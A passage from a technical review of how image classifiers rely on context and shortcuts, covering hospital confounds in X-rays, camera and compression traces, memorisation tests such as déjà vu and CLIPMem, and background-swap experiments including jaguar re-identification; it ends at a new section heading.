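0.731 × 1 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.017 × 0 = 0.929

This is almost exactly the network's 0.931. The match shows that knowing the hospital would be enough to explain the high pooled score, but it doesn't prove that the network followed the rule.

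A separate network, trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of its evidence highlighted the markers that technicians place to show left and right, along with many other parts of the image. These X-rays therefore contain enough information to identify their source, but the pneumonia network could in principle have ignored it.

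A further experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence. They built training groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network did about equally well on new patients from these hospitals and on patients from Indiana. When one had 9% and the other 1%, it did better on new patients from the same two hospitals but not on patients from Indiana.

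The experiment shows that the link between hospital and disease caused the gap between internal and external scores. It is also strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as context, since the design changed nothing else about the groups. It doesn't identify which predictions depended on the hospital or which part of the image revealed it.

Some COVID-19 training sets had a more extreme version of the problem, because they took images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks trained this way did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and that heat maps of what influenced their predictions often highlighted markers and image borders outside the lungs. The drop in performance is well established, and the heat maps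 are evidence that the networks used context, but they don't measure how much of the drop this caused.

### Mammograms from three datasets

Images from different sources still differ after visible markers are removed. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) combined mammograms from a Canadian screening programme with two public collections, one of scanned film and one of digital images from China. They rescaled the brightness of every image, blacked out everything except the breast, cropped the picture and turned the breast to face the same way in each.

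They then passed the images through a network already trained on mammograms, kept that network fixed, and trained only a simple linear classifier on its output. When trained to identify the dataset, the classifier was right for 98.8% to 100% of each dataset's images, with an average AUC of 0.9998. Film grain, detector characteristics and the manufacturers' processing probably made the datasets distinguishable, though the women screened and the cancers selected for each collection differed too.

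Adding cancers from the two public collections to the training data made a classifier worse at finding suspicious mammograms in the Canadian programme. Its AUC was 0.737 when trained on Canadian images alone, 0.644 with abnormal images from the Chinese collection added, 0.640 with those from the film collection added, and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, the classifier caught 66% of suspicious images without the additions and between 53% and 55% with them.

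Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to recognise the source of the images. This is plausible because every added image was abnormal, so any sign of foreign origin perfectly predicted disease in training. Those signs are useless in a test made up only of Canadian images.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In some of their tests, the suspicious images included some from the added collections, while all the normal images were Canadian. A classifier that treated foreign origin as a sign of disease should have classified the foreign images very easily, yet the AUC was only 0.648 to 0.653. Unless the foreign images were a small share of the suspicious ones, the classifier can't have been relying heavily on origin. The added cancers were also more obvious than those found in screening, which could have made the classifier worse at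 recognising subtle ones.

The study shows that adding outside cases to the training data lowered accuracy, and that the images carry a clear signature of their origin. The test images stayed the same throughout, so the new training data caused the loss, not a move to a new hospital. The study doesn't show that the classifier used the signature. Adding normal images from the same outside sources could test this, because origin would then no longer predict disease, but neither public collection contains any.

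### Camera and processing traces

Some context affects the whole image, including the object, because the camera's sensor and lens, sharpening and file compression all change pixel values throughout. These traces remain on the object even after cropping to it or painting over the background.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 encoders retain traces of how an image was captured and processed. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They processed images with known settings and trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from the numbers alone. With encoders trained on pictures and captions, such as CLIP, the classifier could identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy. Chance was 17% for the six compression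 levels and 33% for sharpening and resizing.

Camera settings are harder to test, because people use different cameras for different subjects. An encoder might seem to detect a long lens when it has only detected a bird. To reduce this problem, Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each photograph, which made the subject almost impossible to recognise. They also put each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set, never both. A classifier could still identify the camera's maker more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with some, against a chance level of 11%.

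These tests show that the encoders retain traces of the camera. To test whether the traces affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues labelled each test image by a vote among the most similar training images, and changed only the image processing. In one version, training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and the rest had a different one. In another, the wrong classes shared its compression. Accuracy differed markedly between the two versions for many caption-trained encoders.

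They found a similar effect with real cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then tested whether vision encoders could match a photograph to its partner among many other pictures. One encoder's accuracy was nearly perfect when the other pictures came from the partner's type of camera, but below 85% when they came from the same type as the starting photograph.

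Only the compression changed in the first experiment, so the results show that the encoders used context and that doing so changed their accuracy. The large effects appeared only in the extreme arrangement, where processing was linked to class. When all training images had one compression level and the test image another, or when the levels were random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal.

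In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated where this sensitivity comes from. They assigned each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings, then trained networks on versions of the dataset in which a chosen share of the images had their class's settings and the rest had random ones. When all the settings were random, a classifier could barely recover them from the trained network's output. As the share of images with their class's settings increased, the classifier recovered the settings more accurately and compression interfered more with recognition.

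Strong links also lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images compressed by the same class-to-setting scheme as in training. Both tests used the same networks and pictures, and only the compression differed, so the results establish all three claims for this artificial case: accuracy fell when the link was gone, the network used compression as context, and that use caused at least part of the difference.

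Networks trained with a link between class and compression also retained more information about resizing and camera make. Measurements inside the networks suggest this is because a strong link keeps traces of these properties readable through the last layer. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the traces are easy to read in the early layers but fade in the later ones.

How much this matters in ordinary training is less clear. In the standard ImageNet collection, the natural link between class and JPEG settings is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and weak artificial links caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The links between caption topics and camera settings in a large web collection are stronger, at about 0.26. When Stojnić and colleagues strengthened or weakened those links in subsets of the collection and trained models on them, interference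 from the camera generally rose and fell with the strength of the links.

Randomly changing the colours of training images, blurring them and removing their colour made a network much less sensitive to how an image was processed and which camera took it. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on a test set of artworks, toys and other renditions of objects, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The reduced sensitivity may not explain the whole gain, because the same changes discourage a network from relying on colour and fine texture, which sketches lack.

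### Frequency shortcuts

A network can also rely on a narrow part of the visual signal that people would not notice. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes, each with a frequency and a direction. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these patterns that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) describes a way to search for the image frequencies that a network uses as shortcuts. The method divides the frequencies into large blocks, keeps a random 60% of the blocks and removes the rest from the images. It repeats this with many random selections and keeps those that let the network recognise a class best. It then divides the remaining frequencies into smaller blocks and searches again. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

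For some classes, the remaining 5% was enough. The clearest case in one network was "window screen", which it recognised in 66% of the ordinary test images of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones. The filter probably left the fine mesh and removed whatever else favoured another answer. But these figures cover only images of window screens. A filter that made every picture look like mesh could also produce high figures, so a full test would also need to count how often the network gives that label to filtered images of other things.

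Many frequency shortcuts correspond to textures, and a texture often belongs to the object. Mesh, for example, is a defining feature of a window screen. In such cases, the network relies on a narrow core feature, not on context. The search identifies frequencies without distinguishing the object from its surroundings, so it shows that a small part of the signal is enough for the prediction, but not that the network uses context.

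Wang and colleagues compared classes that showed a frequency shortcut, meaning reliance on a few frequencies, with classes that didn't. The classes with a shortcut did better on newly collected photographs and on photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects, which mostly preserve texture. They did worse on cartoons, paintings and toys, which don't. The two groups did about equally well on sketches.

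This fits Li's result that the same rule can help in one target domain and hurt in another. It isn't a causal test, because classes with a distinctive texture may be easier to recognise in photographs for other reasons. Relying more on such patterns also doesn't always make a network fragile. Of the four networks compared, the one with the most frequency shortcuts scored 57.7% on the degraded photographs, against 48.9% for a ResNet with similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

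## Testing whether a model has memorised particular training images

A network trained without a particular image can't learn anything found only in that image, but it can still learn a pattern shared by thousands of others, such as a hospital's markers. Most tests for instance memorisation rely on this difference.

### The memorisation score

Feldman's criterion, described earlier, counts an image as either memorised or not. The memorisation score turns the criterion into a number:

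score(i) = P(correct on image i, trained with i) − P(correct on image i, trained without i)

Each probability is the share of training runs that produce a model that labels image i correctly. Runs differ because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Suppose someone trains ten networks with each of the following pictures and ten without it.

| Training picture | Correct when trained with it | Correct when trained without it | Score |
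|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Cow in a barn, next to a red bucket | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.7 |
| Badly blurred cow | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 |

The barn picture has a high score because the networks don't learn how to label it from the other pictures. A score of zero is harder to interpret. The networks label the cow on grass correctly whether or not they were trained on it, but they may be relying on either the cow or the grass. The blurred cow also scores zero, because the networks rarely label it correctly even after training on it, so they have neither memorised it nor learned to recognise it.

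Computing the score exactly takes a new set of training runs for every image. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so ten runs without each one would total nearly 13 million. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced the number of runs by training networks on random subsets. Every run then contributes to the score of every image, because each image is either in the subset or not. If 1,000 networks each train on a random half of the images, about 500 of them will have seen any given image and about 500 will not. The resulting score is an estimate for the smaller training set, which has fewer similar images to help the model classify each image.

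About 32% of ImageNet images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more, and removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing any third of a training set is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat, so memorisation need not account for the whole loss. But Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which one training image markedly affected the networks' answers for one test image. This fits their view that memorising a rare example helps a network with similar rare cases.

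### Recovering a missing object from its background

The memorisation score doesn't show which part of an image a network has retained, and it requires a model that outputs labels, which many vision models don't. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. Training makes such a model give similar embeddings (the lists of numbers it produces) to different crops of the same picture, so a crop of water gets an embedding close to that of the swan floating on it. This may happen because swans are often on water, or because the model has memorised this particular picture.

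The déjà vu test tries to tell these apart as follows.

1. Divide ImageNet into a target set, a reference set and a public set of 500,000 labelled images, with no image in more than one set. Train one model on the target set and another in the same way on the reference set.
2. Take an image from the target set and cut out the largest rectangle of background that doesn't overlap the box around any labelled object. Skip the image if this rectangle is smaller than 100 by 100 pixels.
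3. Embed the background with the target model and find the 100 public images with the closest embeddings.
4. Take the most common label among those 100 images as the guess for the missing object.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the reference model, which never saw the image.

The test needs a reference model because a model can guess correctly without having memorised the picture. In one photograph of a dam, the background included part of a concrete structure, and both models retrieved pictures of dams. In another, the background was only water. The reference model retrieved things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, while the target model still retrieved dams. Each image falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the target model, the reference model, both or neither guessed correctly.

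| Target model's guess | Reference model's guess | Group |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | memorised |
| right | right | correlated |
| wrong | right | misrepresented |
| wrong | wrong | unassociated |

Meehan and colleagues focused on VICReg, a common self-supervised method. After 1,000 passes through 300,000 images, more than 15% of the tested images were in the memorised group, while the misrepresented group stayed below 5%. The target model should not do worse than the reference model on its own training images, so the misrepresented group is probably due to chance. If chance put about as many images in the memorised group, VICReg had memorised at least 10% of the tested images.

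Memorisation was strongest for images whose 100 neighbours agreed most closely on a label. For the 1% with the closest agreement, the target model's prediction was right nearly 95% of the time. The retrieved pictures sometimes matched details that ImageNet doesn't label. For example, given only the backgrounds of two photographs, one of a European badger and one of an American badger, the target model retrieved badgers of the matching species.

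The déjà vu score used to compare models is the target model's accuracy minus the reference model's, each measured on the 20% of images on which that model was most confident. The score rose from under 10 percentage points after 250 passes through the data to over 30 after 1,000. Across training methods it ranged from 8 to 33 points, and a network trained with labels scored 8.9. Larger networks memorised more, but increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images made almost no difference.

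An ordinary check for overfitting did not detect the increase. In this check, a simple classifier is trained on the embeddings, and its accuracy on training images is compared with its accuracy on new ones. The gap between the two accuracies changed by only a few points after 250 passes, while the déjà vu score tripled.

The result also depends on which layer the tester examines. Developers usually discard the last few layers of a self-supervised model after training. In models trained with VICReg, almost all the memorisation was in those layers. In models trained with SimCLR, another method, the retained layers memorised about as much as the discarded ones. A high déjà vu score on the final output therefore doesn't establish that a classifier built on the retained layers can use the memorised information.

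The correlated group is more relevant to shortcuts than the memorised one. In that group, even a model that was never trained on the picture can infer the object from the background, and source-domain memorisation retains this kind of link. The déjà vu score subtracts the link as a confound, so a model could rely heavily on the background and still score zero. Neither group shows what the model does with a whole image, because the object is missing throughout the test.

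### Testing released models without training a second one

The two-model test is hard to apply to an already released model, because such models have usually trained on the whole dataset, which leaves too few images for a comparable reference model. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2024) replaces the reference model with a simpler predictor. It trains the predictor on 300,000 ImageNet images and measures memorisation on another 300,000 that the predictor has not seen.

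One version of the predictor is a ResNet trained to name the missing object directly from the background. The other uses naive Bayes, a calculation based on counts. A tagging program lists what is visible in the background, and each tag raises or lowers the probability of each label:

P(label | tags) = P(label) × the product, over all tags, of P(tag | label) / P(tag)

Suppose one image in 1,000 is labelled "microwave", and a background has the tags "stove" and "kitchen". "Stove" appears in 20% of microwave backgrounds but only 1% of all backgrounds, which multiplies the probability of "microwave" by 20. "Kitchen" appears in 30% of microwave backgrounds and 2% of all backgrounds, which multiplies it by 15. The estimated probability is then 0.001 × 20 × 15 = 0.30, probably far higher than for any other label. If a released model also recovers "microwave" from this background, the test attributes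 this to correlation. If the model recovers "shopping cart" from a background whose tags don't suggest one, the test counts the image as memorised. The calculation treats tags as independent given the label, which "stove" and "kitchen" clearly are not, so the 0.30 is better read as a score than as a true probability.

On average, the simple predictors were about as accurate as self-supervised reference models. The one-model and two-model tests found similar amounts of memorisation, but they often disagreed about individual images. The sets of images that different reference models got right overlapped by only about 40%, even when all the models were self-supervised. The ResNet also failed to recover the object in 42% of the images where three self-supervised reference models all recovered it. If a released model recovers the object in one of those images, the one-model test wrongly classifies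 the image as memorised. The one-model test is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether a model has memorised a particular photograph.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied the test to released versions of VICReg and two other self-supervised models, Barlow Twins and DINO. All three had memorised some images, though DINO had memorised the fewest. Each had memorised less than a version of the same model trained on 300,000 images. The researchers suggest that the released models generalise better because they trained on more data. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images made almost no difference. The benefit may appear only with larger sets, or the released models may differ in other training settings.

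Memorisation tended to occur in images where the background had no clear link to the object, whereas shortcuts need a background that predicts the label across many images. A model can both memorise images and use shortcuts, but a list of its most memorised images does not reliably show which backgrounds it relies on.

*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) gives another reason for caution about the déjà vu test. It compared the test with SSLMem, a score based on how consistently a model embeds altered versions of an image when trained with that image and when trained without it. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, scored much higher on the déjà vu test than other self-supervised models did. This is probably because filling in gaps teaches a model to link parts of the background with objects, which the test detects.

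### Memorised images and captions

CLIP learns from pictures paired with captions, so it can memorise the pairing as well as the picture. In *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) adapted the déjà vu test to start from the caption instead of the background. The model uses a training caption to retrieve similar public images, and the tester checks whether those images contain the objects in the original training image. They found that the models retained information about individual objects beyond what the caption or general correlations would supply.

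Kokhlikyan and colleagues simplified this test too, replacing the reference CLIP model with a language model that finds similar captions. They measured memorisation as the share of training images on which CLIP identified the objects more precisely than the reference did, minus the share on which it was less precise. For a CLIP model they trained, the difference was 0.07 with the simpler test and 0.06 with the two-model test. For a released CLIP model trained on a public collection of 15 million captioned images, it was also 0.07.

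These tests need a program that detects objects reliably and a public collection similar to the training data. CLIPMem, a measure that Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, introduced, needs no object detector. It starts from an alignment score, which is high when a model embeds an image close to its own caption and far from unrelated ones:

alignment = similarity(image, its caption) − average similarity(image, unrelated captions) − average similarity(unrelated images, the caption)

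CLIPMem = alignment in a model trained with the pair − alignment in a model trained without it

Suppose the image and its caption have a similarity of 0.80 in the model trained with them and 0.40 in the model trained without them, and that both averages are 0.10 in each model. Subtracting both averages gives alignment scores of 0.60 and 0.20, so CLIPMem, the difference between them, is 0.40. A simple picture with an accurate caption would align well in both models, so its CLIPMem would be close to zero.

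Training two models for every image-caption pair would take too much computation, so Wang and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 pairs that the other never saw and used the same two models to score all of them. Both models were trained on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. The average memorisation score was 0.438. When they shuffled the captions of 500 of the pairs, those pairs averaged 0.586 and the other 4,500 averaged 0.440. Wrong captions therefore increased memorisation of the pairs they were attached to, with little effect on the correctly captioned pairs.

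Removing up to about 100 of the most memorised pairs from COCO and retraining the model improved its accuracy on ImageNet, measured with a simple classifier trained on its embeddings. At some point between 400 and 800 pairs, removing the most memorised ones began to give lower accuracy than removing pairs at random. This is probably because the pairs with the highest memorisation scores are wrongly captioned and harm the model, while the next highest are unusual but correct and help it with rare cases.

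CLIPMem scores a picture and its caption together. A high score can come from the object, the background or odd wording in the caption, so it can't establish that a model has memorised context. None of these experiments with self-supervised models or CLIP changed the relation between background and object at test time, so they provide no direct evidence about shortcut failures.

### Memorisation in stained and infrared tissue images

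The study of prostate tissue by Oh and colleagues compares memorisation with loss of accuracy on new patients. Its "domains" are two ways of imaging the same tissue, ordinary stained slides and infrared images, rather than different hospitals. The researchers divided tissue from 14 patients into 9,639 small images and repeated the experiment with 15 different splits of the patients into training and test groups.

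To avoid retraining for every image, they removed only the hardest 5% of training images, which are the most likely to need memorising. They ranked difficulty by combining seven measures, including how late a network learned an image, how often it forgot the image again and how unusual the image was for its class. They then compared accuracy on this hard set H with and without it in training:

memorisation on H ≈ accuracy on H when trained with H − accuracy on H when trained without H

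This was 4.9 percentage points higher for stained slides than for infrared images. Removing the hard images barely changed test accuracy for stained slides but raised it by 2.36 points for infrared images. Oh and colleagues attribute the infrared networks' larger loss on new patients to shared spurious patterns, and suggest that removing the hard images disrupted some of those patterns.

A further experiment supports part of this explanation. The researchers reduced each infrared image to a single average spectrum, which removed all spatial detail, and retrained the networks. Test accuracy fell by less than half a point, whereas the same treatment lowered accuracy on the stained slides by more than 20 points. The shapes and textures in the tissue therefore added almost nothing to the infrared networks' accuracy on new patients. But the spectrum is partly a core feature, because it reflects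 the chemistry of the tumour, so relying on it isn't the same as relying on context.

Removing hard images may have improved the network for another reason. Pathologists labelled the tissue from stained slides, so some of the hardest infrared images may have had labels that were difficult to justify from the infrared signal. Removing such images can improve a network whether or not it relies on a shared misleading pattern.

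Removing only a few images at a time can also hide memorisation of a patient. Each patient contributed nearly 700 images on average, so a network could still learn to recognise a particular patient's tissue without a few of them. Measured memorisation would then be low, even though what the network had learned was useless for other patients.

Example-tied dropout is a method for blocking memorisation directly. It reserves some of a network's units for individual training images and switches them off during testing. With this method, accuracy on infrared images rose from 76.4% to 78.8%, still well short of the 83.9% for stained slides. Several methods that don't target memorisation gave similar gains, and the margins of error were larger than the gain. A larger improvement would be expected if memorising single images were the main cause of the infrared networks' poor results and the method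 had blocked it.

### Whether memorising images causes failures under shift

A model can fail under shift without memorising any image, as the best source predictor does in the two-cue example.

However, memorisation can make a shortcut worse. Bayat and colleagues showed this by changing only the noise unique to each example in their artificial data. This was a causal test, but they ran it on a simple model.

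The evidence from photographs is weaker. A method called TRAK can estimate how much each training image raises the network's confidence in that image's own label, without retraining for every image. In the Waterbirds training set, exceptions such as waterbirds on land had higher scores than typical images. Memorisation-aware training, which improved accuracy on the worst group, also lowered the scores overall and made them similar across groups.

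This pattern would be expected if memorisation caused the failure, but also if memorisation were only a consequence of it. A network that already relies on the background has to fit the exceptions one by one, which raises their memorisation scores. Once memorisation-aware training has taught the network to recognise the bird, it has less left to memorise, so the scores would fall because the shortcut had weakened.

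A stronger test would be to train networks on the same images, with the same link between background and label, and vary only how easily they can memorise individual examples. If the networks that memorise less also lose less accuracy when the backgrounds change, memorisation contributes to the loss. Example-tied dropout comes close to this design, but the tissue experiment did not change the context in a controlled way.

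For source-domain memorisation, it makes more sense to leave out a whole site than a single image. The score would then compare accuracy on the same new images from a site, with and without other images from that site in training, for a fixed total number of training images. The camera-trap experiment compared familiar sites with different, unfamiliar ones, so some of its gap could reflect harder images at the new sites. Testing on the same images would remove that difference. A high score could still come from the site's lighting, camera angles or mix of species rather than its background.

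## Removing the object or the background to test a prediction

Leaving a site out of training shows what that site contributed, but it requires training the model again. An intervention test keeps the trained model and changes the image. If a model labels a photograph "cow", a tester can erase the cow, erase the pasture, move the cow to a beach or paint over the photographer's signature, and check whether the label changes.

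### What each test can show

| Test | What the model receives | What the tester measures | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | The pasture without the cow | How often the model still answers "cow" | The background is enough to produce the label |
| Object only | The cow without the pasture | How often the answer changes | The background contributed to the answer |
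| Swapped background | The same cow on grass and on sand | The difference in accuracy or score | The kind of background affects the answer |
| Marker added or removed | The same picture with and without the signature | How often the answer changes | The marker affects the answer |

As with the plant patches described earlier, a model that predicts "cow" from the background alone may not have used the background when the cow was visible. Testing the object alone can also fail to reveal that the model uses the background, because the cow and the pasture may each be enough to produce the label. Swapping the background is more informative because it makes the two cues conflict. If the model labels the cow on sand "camel", the sand affected the label more than the cow did in that picture.

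Comparing scores as well as labels can reveal effects that don't change the label. For example, moving a cow from grass to sand might lower its score from 0.95 to 0.60, a large drop, while the label stays the same. A single swap is weak evidence about one photograph because the new background may contain something else that affects the answer, so it helps to try several backgrounds.

All these conclusions assume that the edit changed only what the tester meant to change, which is hard to achieve.

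### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet and Waterbirds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran background-only, object-only and swap tests on ImageNet photographs, making several edited versions of each. They used part of the collection, sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

Networks trained on backgrounds alone labelled about 40–50% of test images correctly, so the backgrounds carry information about the label. Because these networks had nothing else to learn from, networks trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes are a better test of what normal training produces. They still scored between 42% and 46% when given only a background. Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes scored between 12% and 21%.

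For the swap test, Xiao and colleagues cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In one version, that photograph was of the same class, so a dog might move from one dog photograph to another. In the other, it was of a random class. The table shows the networks with the smallest and largest differences between the two versions.

| Network | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background | Difference between the two swaps |
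|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference (trained on all of ImageNet) | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Largest difference (trained on the nine classes) | 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 points |

The same-class version is a control. The first network lost 13.9 points even when the new background came from the right class, probably because of rough edges, imperfect cut-outs and objects that didn't fit their new scene. Without the control, a tester would have compared 96.2% with 76.3% and attributed a loss of 19.9 points, instead of 6.0, to the mismatch between object and background class.

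The same problem affects a figure that Xiao and colleagues report for individual images. A network classified about 35% of test images correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. Xiao and colleagues describe these images as needing their backgrounds, but the cutting and pasting must have caused some of the failures, so the true share is probably lower than 35%.

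They also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network give the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background did this for 52% of the objects that weren't insects. These are worst cases found by trying many combinations, so they don't measure how often a network would fail on ordinary photographs.

When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to about 15%. It scored 17.3 points higher than a network trained on the original photographs when both were tested on objects with random backgrounds, but lower on the originals. This is causal evidence that the ordinary network relied on backgrounds because they were linked to class in its training images.

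It is still unclear why networks trained on all of ImageNet relied less on backgrounds. Training on finer classes reduced the difference between the two swaps by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly changed it. The more accurate ImageNet networks tended to score higher on backgrounds alone, but they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed. A high background-only score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network will fail on unusual backgrounds.

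Waterbirds, the dataset of pasted birds described earlier, dates from about the same time and includes swapped backgrounds by design. In the standard version, about 95% of the training birds are on the matching background, while in the test set each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Networks also train on pasted birds, so the pasted edges are not new to them at test time. However, each bird appears on only one background, so the usual comparison is between groups of different birds and can't show whether a network would have labelled a particular waterbird differently on land.

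### Outlines and unfamiliar pixels

If a tester removes a cow from an image by painting it black, the gap is still shaped like a cow, and the model may recognise the outline. Because of this outline leakage, the tester would mistake information from the animal's outline for information from the background. A black rectangle hides the outline but still reveals the object's position, size and proportions.

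To avoid leaving a black gap where the object had been, Xiao and colleagues made one set of backgrounds by cutting the largest clear strip from beside the object and repeating it over the gap. They avoided programs that learn to fill gaps from other photographs. A program that had learned that insects often sit on flowers might put an insect back on a flower after the tester had removed one.

The pixels used to fill in a removed object can also affect the prediction directly. Few training photographs contain a flat black area, so a network may respond to one in a way that has little to do with the missing object. This is called missingness bias. For example, if replacing a cow with a grey patch changes the prediction from "cow" to "boulder", the model may have classified the patch as a boulder, and it might still have predicted "cow" for an empty pasture.

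In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia, then replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that take both images and text answered "no" whenever they gave an answer. A classifier that takes only images answered "yes" for 77% of the questions with noise and 84% of those with the cat.

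Neither replacement contained any medical evidence, yet they pushed different models towards opposite answers. Covering part of an X-ray could make a finding disappear from the answers of a model that tends to say "no" to unusual images, even if the covered part was irrelevant. A model that tends to say "yes" could keep reporting the finding even if it had been using the covered part. Covering a small area should usually have a weaker effect than replacing the whole image.

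To estimate the effect of the cover itself, the tester can cover an equally large area elsewhere in the image. The tester can also fill the covered area in several ways, because a result that appears with only one kind of filling probably comes from the filling. Vision transformers can sometimes run without the patches that show the object, so they need no filling.

### Recognising jaguars from their surroundings

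Generative programs can now fill the gap left by a removed object with realistic scenery, so the object's outline no longer shows. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) used this technique to test models that identify individual jaguars. Each jaguar has its own pattern of spots, so researchers can follow one animal over time by matching its pattern across photographs. A model could instead match the photographs by their backgrounds.

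The test used 371 photographs from the Pantanal, a wetland in Brazil. For each photograph, the model ranked the other 370 by similarity, and a good model would put pictures of the same jaguar first. Mean average precision measures how close the ranking comes to this. Suppose a jaguar has two other photographs, which the model ranks first and fourth. Precision, the share of photographs so far that show the right jaguar, is 1 at the first match and 2/4 = 0.5 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The final score averages these values so that every jaguar counts equally, however many photographs it has.

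Rueda-Toicen and colleagues used a segmentation program to outline the jaguar in each photograph, then made two edited versions. One kept only the jaguar. For the other, they removed the jaguar and had an image generator fill the gap with jungle plants, with instructions not to include any animals. They ran the whole matching test on each version and calculated

background ratio = score on filled backgrounds / score on cut-out jaguars

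A ratio of 0.5 means that the model scored half as well from the surroundings as from the animal, and a ratio above 1 means that it scored better from the surroundings. The researchers used the 16 models "frozen", meaning without further training. The table shows eight of them, along with their ratios when the researchers left a black gap instead of filling it.

| Model | Score on cut-out jaguar | Score on filled background | Ratio | Ratio with black gap |
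|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| MiewID-MSv3 | 0.304 | 0.178 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| EVA-02 | 0.303 | 0.200 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| DINOv3-ViT | 0.296 | 0.228 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| ResNet50 | 0.227 | 0.205 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.199 | 0.206 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| meFeM-B | 0.198 | 0.223 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 0.278 | 1.17 | 1.27 |

MiewID-MSv2, which had already been trained on wildlife photographs, had the lowest ratio, 0.52. I-JEPA, a general self-supervised model, had the highest, 1.17. Twelve of the 16 models had a ratio of at least 1 when the gap was black, but only three did when it was filled. Much of the apparent use of the background had therefore come from the jaguar's outline or the edges of the gap. Even so, the two ratios ranked a larger set of 102 models, including versions trained further on jaguars, almost identically.

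A model can also have a high ratio because it recognises the animal poorly. DINOv3-ViT scored higher than EfficientNetV2-M on backgrounds (0.228 against 0.206), but its ratio was lower because it was much better at recognising the jaguar. A model that ranked photographs at random would score about equally badly on both versions and have a ratio near 1, even though it used neither the jaguar nor the background. I-JEPA is a clearer case of a model using background information, because its background score was the highest of all 16.

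The ratio can also fall without a drop in the background score. When Rueda-Toicen and colleagues trained MiewID-MSv2 further on cut-out jaguars, its ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.31. Its background score barely changed, from 0.151 to 0.148, while its score on the animal rose from 0.292 to 0.472. After similar training, the ratio for DINOv3-ViT also fell, although its background score rose from 0.228 to 0.244. A different training method reduced MiewID-MSv3's background score from 0.178 to 0.105. Both scores should therefore be reported alongside the ratio.

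Even a high background score doesn't show how a model matches complete photographs. Most of the frozen models scored within 0.01 of each other on complete photographs and cut-out jaguars, so adding the background made little overall difference. I-JEPA scored 0.238 on both, but 0.278 when the jaguar was missing. The background may still have helped with some photographs and hurt with others, which an average would hide.

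Several photographs of a jaguar may come from one sighting, with the same riverbank and light. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but they compared only the cut-out animals, so two photographs of the same scene could remain if the jaguar had moved. A model can match such photographs by general visual similarity without having learned any link between the riverbank and the jaguar. A high background score for the frozen models therefore suggests that they may match the wrong photographs when a jaguar appears somewhere new, but it is not evidence of source-domain memorisation.

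The researchers used the same request for lush jungle plants to fill in every photograph, including any taken on open water or sand. This may have made different backgrounds look more alike and lowered the scores. They generated three fillings for each image to check for random variation, but used the same request for all three.

### Covering findings in chest X-rays

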